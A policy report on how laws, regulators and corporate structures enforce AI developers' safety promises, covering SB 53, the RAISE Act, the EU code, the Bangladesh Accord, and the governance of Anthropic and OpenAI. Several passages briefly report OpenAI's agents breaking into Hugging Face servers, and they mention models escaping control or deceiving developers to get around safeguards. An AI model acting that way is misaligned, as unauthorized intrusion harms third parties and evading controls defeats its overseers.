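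State officials have focused on OpenAI. In June a coalition of state attorneys general began investigating its advertising, its handling of health data and its effects on minors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). On the day of the federal subpoenas, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

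OpenAI faced more demands after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how fifteen states asked the company for an explanation. Alabama issued a subpoena in August over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California served its own subpoena on September 29.

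### Misleading investors

Regulators have used securities law to punish false safety claims after a disaster. In January 2019 a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent safety certificates for its dams while assuring investors that it followed the strictest international practices. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the case in 2023. The accusation concerned certificates and engineering standards, which investigators could check. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over vaguer statements, such as a company's "commitment to safety", because they don't expect a reasonable investor to rely on them.

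People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false prospectus without proving that the company intended to mislead them. This gives a company like Anthropic a strong reason to describe dangers frankly in its prospectus. But securities law compensates investors for their own losses. If a company made more money by breaking a safety promise and releasing a model early, its shareholders would have no losses to sue over, even if the public were in greater danger.

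Several officials tried to use Anthropic's IPO to get answers about safety. New York City Comptroller Mark Levine urged the company to postpone it until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic, so Levine had little power as an investor.

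On October 27 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Anthropic whether its safety controls were keeping up with its models and how selling shares would affect the risks. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that she wanted answers by November 3. Also on October 27, three senior House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies to list every known case in which a model had escaped control or got around safeguards. The letters did not stop the share sale.

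### California's duty to publish a policy and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, and handles risks from models it uses internally.

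The law turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

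But the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can weaken them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does more to expose such changes than to prevent them. The attorney general could sue a company for breaking a strict rule, but not for replacing it with a lenient one and explaining why.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework it writes for regulators. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The company might still be sued if it made false statements about that policy, but it is unclear whether breaking it would in itself violate the law.

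Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Unlike most of its rivals, Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

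Without audits, officials may not learn about a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's special protection for whistleblowers covers only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. They may report violations and serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and can sue if the company retaliates. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

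These provisions don't mention outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general, although METR would probably understand the technical details better.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that governments need evidence about AI's dangers before they can write good detailed rules, and that the law will produce some. They also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the state office that receives the companies' reports. Experts in this field are scarce and often move among developers, donors and government.

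### The first tests of SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public allegation of an SB 53 violation, arguing that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex had broken both the law and the company's own framework. If courts accept OpenAI's defense that the framework was ambiguous, companies will have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports another weakness: SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, an omission that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called a mistake. Most of the law's definitions of a "critical safety incident" require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to occur. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this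 happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An alarming break-in to another company's servers may therefore meet none of these conditions.

California is investigating the attack anyway and monitoring whether the wider industry complies with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Bonta has mentioned laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy. He has not announced a lawsuit under SB 53, and older, more general laws have so far been more useful to officials.

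Around December 1, Bonta and a state senator proposed a stronger bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a set of amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. The maximum penalties also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

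New York's amended act copies much of California's SB 53 but is stricter in a few places. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, whereas California asks how it "approaches" each one. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York also creates an office that can write further rules, and developers share the cost of running it. As with Gujarat's central pool, the companies pay for oversight but can't choose who does it. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

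The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign as a recognized way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

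The code requires more of a framework than the American laws do. Developers of the most capable models must assess four named dangers, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, though the European Commission can question their choice. They must also send regulators a report on each model before releasing it in Europe, and in most cases they need an independent outside evaluation.

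The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine had become public by early December, which isn't surprising after four months.

### A contract with workers

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Managers had ordered them back to work a day after large cracks appeared. Western clothing brands had codes of conduct for their suppliers, and auditors had visited factories in the building without examining its structure.

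Within weeks, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 eventually joined. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. If a factory needed repairs, the brands had to make sure it could afford them, and they had to stop buying from any factory that refused. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the decision.

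The unions used that power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands for failing to make suppliers fix hazards quickly enough. Both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went to repairs at more than 150 factories.

The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers. By 2020, when it handed its work in Bangladesh to a new national body, the factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards that engineers found in the first inspections. Many repairs took years longer than planned. The inspections also did not yet cover boilers in 2017, when a boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory the Accord had inspected. But no disaster close to the size of Rana Plaza has struck the country's garment factories since.

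The contract may not fully explain the Accord's results. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies ran a rival program that didn't let unions take them to arbitration, and it also reported fixing more than 90% of hazards by the end of 2018. That program covered fewer than half as many factories and operated alongside the Accord, under the same public pressure. In a randomized experiment at 84 of its suppliers, the economist Laura Boudreau found that pressure from the brands strengthened factories' safety committees and slightly improved safety. Threatening to withdraw orders can evidently improve safety without a union contract, at least while the public is watching.

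AI has nothing quite like the Accord. Garment workers had unions that could sign for them, but no organization represents everyone an AI catastrophe might harm. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, who approved the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding commitments on safety and security.

Developers could also give an outside organization the right to enforce a promise. For example, a company could promise not to weaken its safety thresholds for three years and let an evaluator or group of customers take it to arbitration if it broke that promise. If several developers signed such an agreement, none would have to worry that the others were ignoring the rules. Their lawyers would need to check that an agreement among competitors didn't violate antitrust law.

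### Who can sue, and for how much

| Rule | Who can bring a case? | How much can it cost? | What must they prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US organic law** | The Department of Agriculture, or prosecutors in fraud cases | Originally $10,000 per violation, since raised for inflation; prison for fraud | The seller knowingly misused the label |
| **US advertising law** | The FTC and states; customers under many state laws | Often no federal fine for a first offense; more than $50,000 per violation of an FTC order | The claim would probably mislead reasonable customers |
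| **US securities law, for a prospectus** | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Investors' losses, and penalties in government cases | An important statement was false or misleading |
| **SB 53** | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The company broke its framework, failed to publish or report, or made an unreasonable false statement |
| **RAISE Act** | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Much the same as in California |
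| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | The developer broke the act intentionally or negligently |
| **Bangladesh Accord** | The unions and brands that signed it | Whatever the arbitrators award | A signer broke the contract |

California's penalty is tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, or about $67 billion a year. A European fine could reach about $2 billion at that rate.

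A lawsuit can hurt a company more than the penalty does, because it exposes internal documents and damages the company's reputation. SB 53 also has no rule for counting violations, so a missing safeguard might count as one violation or as a new one each day. Still, suppose a week's delay would cost Anthropic 1% of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine for one violation than wait.

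It also matters who can sue. An attorney general may have too few experts, other priorities or political reasons not to bring a case. The Accord gave the right to sue to unions, whose members would die if a building collapsed. SB 53 gives the public no such right, although employees can sue over retaliation.

### Will companies promise less?

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer promises. Financial forecasts provide some evidence of this. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue US companies over forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology and drug companies issued more forecasts after the change. If fear of lawsuits discouraged forecasts, it could also discourage specific safety promises, since they too concern an uncertain future.

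Anthropic's decision to keep its voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 framework fits this pattern. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company also dropped its commitment to pause. But it gave competition as its main reason, and no public evidence shows that the law influenced the decision.

When companies stop making empty claims, buyers have more reason to believe the remaining ones. But the public is worse off when a sincere company withdraws a difficult promise because it can't be certain of keeping it. SB 53 reduces that risk with an exception for good-faith statements, but a company can still face a penalty if it tries to follow its framework and fails.

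The best answer is to set some requirements for every developer, whatever it has promised. The EU code does this by naming the risks that companies must assess. If a law required every developer to run certain tests, a company couldn't avoid them by leaving them out of its own framework. The government would need to update those requirements as the technology changed, though, and companies can update voluntary policies more quickly.

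### Federal bills in late 2026

Three major proposals in Congress would move toward giving safety claims legal force, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. None had become law by December 4.

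Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This liability would help with the problem of companies promising less, because victims could sue even if the company had promised nothing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin.

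Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Politico published it in October, and safety advocates then called it weaker than the main bill before Congress at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

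Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

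## Company structures meant to protect a mission

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its own safety framework as long as it explains why. The board of directors ultimately makes that decision, and in most companies the shareholders elect the board. Anthropic and OpenAI have given much of that power to people who are supposed to put the mission first. An ice cream maker, a clothing company and several large Danish firms tried similar structures earlier, with very different results.

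### What a public benefit corporation must do

Both developers are public benefit corporations under a Delaware law from 2013. Their directors must consider the shareholders' interests, the company's stated purpose and the people whom the company materially affects. The law doesn't specify how much weight each deserves. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* notes that the board decides. Courts will accept the board's decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would approve it.

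Only shareholders can sue over this duty, so people whom a model might harm cannot sue unless they own stock. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, 2% of the company was worth about $35 billion, so going public lowered the threshold to $2 million and made a lawsuit much more feasible. But a shareholder who sued to delay a profitable model would have to pay legal fees and, if she won, would reduce the value of her own shares. Courts have decided hardly any cases about whether directors struck the balance properly.

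The form mainly helps directors who already want to put the mission first, because investors would find it hard to sue them for delaying a model. This benefit is modest, since directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion. Directors who are reluctant to put the mission first can release the model and say they considered everyone's interests.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the sale contract created an independent board to protect the ice cream company's social mission. Unilever could appoint only a minority of the board. The independent directors chose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and it appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

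For about two decades Ben & Jerry's campaigned on issues such as climate change and same-sex marriage, and Unilever had little reason to interfere because the campaigns suited the brand. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several US states pulled pension money out of Unilever in response. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever, failed to get an injunction and settled that December.

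Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of blocking the company's statements about Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive over the company's activism. *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (Lyubomirova, 2026) describes the dispute as one over board independence, governance and control of the brand.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for directors on Ben & Jerry's board, which forced out its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving members. The following August, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026) referred to the people behind the case as "former" independent directors.

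That month a federal judge dismissed major parts of the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the fight was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026).

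Ben & Jerry's contract with Unilever gave the ice cream company's board authority over its social mission and Unilever authority over the business. The decision about sales in the West Bank involved both, and Unilever believed it was entitled to sell the business there even though the board considered the matter part of the social mission. The board's only remedy was a lawsuit, which took years, and meanwhile the owner could change the rules about who sat on the board.

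Another weakness was that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity, relied on the parent company's contributions. In July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk because its funding had been cut. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to paying (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

Magnum alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal had earlier dismissed the company's criticism of her as an attempt to discredit her. Whoever is right, directors who choose their own successors and never have to leave can become unaccountable, and term limits are a normal remedy. But Magnum imposed the limit while those directors were pursuing a lawsuit.

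### Patagonia and the Danish foundations

Yvon Chouinard, who founded the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, avoided a hostile owner by not selling the company. In 2022 his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the company's spare profits, which Patagonia expected to be about $100 million a year, on environmental causes. The trust must approve changes to the company's charter and chooses its board.

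Patagonia's ownership structure separates control from money. The people who run the trust can't enrich themselves by abandoning the mission, the nonprofit that receives the profits can't outvote them, and no investor is waiting to sell. But the Chouinard family still chooses the trust's leaders, so the structure hasn't been tested by a serious conflict between those leaders and the founder, Yvon Chouinard. The mission may become much harder to interpret once he is no longer there to explain what he meant.

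Denmark has longer experience with foundation ownership, and foundations there control some of the country's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that foundation-owned companies kept their managers longer, borrowed less and survived longer than other firms. This doesn't prove that foundations cause stability, since founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already doing well.

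Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also studied how closely Danish foundations were tied to the companies they owned. Companies performed better when they had more distance from their foundations, for example because fewer people served on both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen measured financial performance, so their results don't show that distance protects a social mission. But a foundation board made up of the company's own directors would have trouble supervising them for any purpose.

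A Danish foundation with enough votes can replace a company's directors without going to court. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about three-quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk, pushed out the company's chair and six other directors because it wanted faster changes after a slump in the share price.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). At first the trust could choose one of Anthropic's five directors. It now elects four of seven and can remove them.

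The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who calls relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

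Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in it. Trustees can still have an interest in a future job there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). There is no sign that the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected his work as a trustee, but requiring a few years between the two roles would remove the doubt.

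Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold power through a company they own together. It has a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. A founder can therefore give away nearly all of their own stock and still have a say in how that share is voted. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders can't agree, the share is voted the way public shareholders vote. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the jointly owned company for 90 days.

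According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The argument is serious because impatient investors can't vote out Anthropic's leaders for spending months making a model safer, and the trust's directors have no reason to try. Ben & Jerry's never had that protection, because its founders sold the whole company.

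Founder control does not protect against the founders themselves, though. The trust is meant to provide that protection, but the founders can help abolish it. NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a fight over delaying a model. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from the prospectus.

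Critics had suspected something like this for years. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the trust's details and that stockholders could apparently overrule it. The terms that have since emerged are better in one respect than critics might have feared, because a single founder who sides with the trustees can save the trust. Anthropic says it needs "long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and a trust that nobody could dissolve might do great harm if its trustees became incompetent or corrupt.

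The trust has been slow to use its power. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was still empty in early October, five months after the director Jay Kreps resigned. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, the trust had temporarily lost its majority.

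Its control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had full legal authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff. In November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety.

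In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control but owns 26% of the equity. To get the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept the change, OpenAI made commitments, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or give other shareholders a vote on directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must weigh those interests against others.

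The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School said the committee would have a "pretty active role" under OpenAI's deal with California, and found it unusual for a minority owner to have such oversight (Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)).

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Management may have agreed to these delays easily because they were short.

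The coalition also listed reasons for doubt. All the committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. A committee can't stop something that management hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

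Another problem is the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, counts only two of the foundation's 11 directors who don't sit on both boards, Kolter and Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for appointing a second such director.

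Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when directors serve on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation says its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and Christiano's record fits that description, but he has only one vote in 11.

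OpenAI has an outside enforcer in the California attorney general, who can take disputes over their agreement to court and must consent before OpenAI can end it. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so no official has the same standing to defend its mission.

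| | Who appoints the guardians? | Who can remove or override them? | What can they block? | Where does the money come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben & Jerry's independent board** | Mostly the board itself | The owner, by changing the rules on eligibility | In theory, threats to the social mission and brand | The owner controls the budget |
| **Patagonia Purpose Trust** | The founding family | The founding family | Changes to the charter; it also chooses the board | The company; spare profits go to a separate nonprofit |
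| **Anthropic's trust** | The trustees | All seven founders with a shareholder majority | Nothing directly, but it elects four of seven directors | Trustees hold no financial interest in Anthropic |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | Its own board | Its own board; attorneys general can enforce its duties | Model releases, a sale or a change of mission | Mostly its 26% stake in OpenAI |

### A dispute over a profitable model

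Suppose a developer has finished a model that would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, but its safety tests are inconclusive. The guardians want three more months of testing, which would cost up to $3 billion in sales, and management wants to release the model now.

At Anthropic, the trustees couldn't order the delay. They would need the four directors they elected to agree with them and outvote the other three. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on such a question, so the directors might first have to insist on deciding it. If the directors sided with management, the trust could replace them, but finding new ones takes weeks, and the company could release the model in a day.

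If the four directors voted for a delay, management would probably have to accept it or leave. The founders couldn't remove those directors with their 50.1% vote. They could only try to dissolve the trust, which would require one another's support and that of enough other shareholders. Employees might help, because they hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to NPR, and a 5% fall in the share price would cost them nearly $12 billion. But many of them joined for the mission, and a public fight to abolish the trust could lower the share price more than a three-month delay would.

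At OpenAI, the safety committee could order the delay itself. Management couldn't lawfully argue that the lost revenue mattered more, but it could argue that the mission required a quick release, for instance because a less careful rival was about to take the lead. If the company released the model anyway, the foundation could dismiss the company's directors, but nine of the 11 people voting on the dismissal would be company directors. They could also avoid the conflict by replacing the committee's members or narrowing its powers, although OpenAI has promised to warn the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

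The foundation would also lose money by insisting, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing. The foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September, so a 5% fall would cost it about $10 billion that it could have spent on charity.

The people charged with protecting the mission therefore have stronger power at OpenAI, while those at Anthropic are more separate from the company they oversee. A short delay would probably be easier to get at OpenAI, where the committee has already obtained two. At both companies, a long delay that seriously hurt the business would depend on whether employees accepted it, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023.

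Anthropic and OpenAI could each borrow from the other's structure. Anthropic's trust could get the right to halt a release directly, instead of having to replace directors to influence the decision. OpenAI could fill most of the foundation's board with people who don't sit on the company's board, and give the safety committee its own staff. These changes wouldn't require a new law, and their cost would be trivial for companies of this size.
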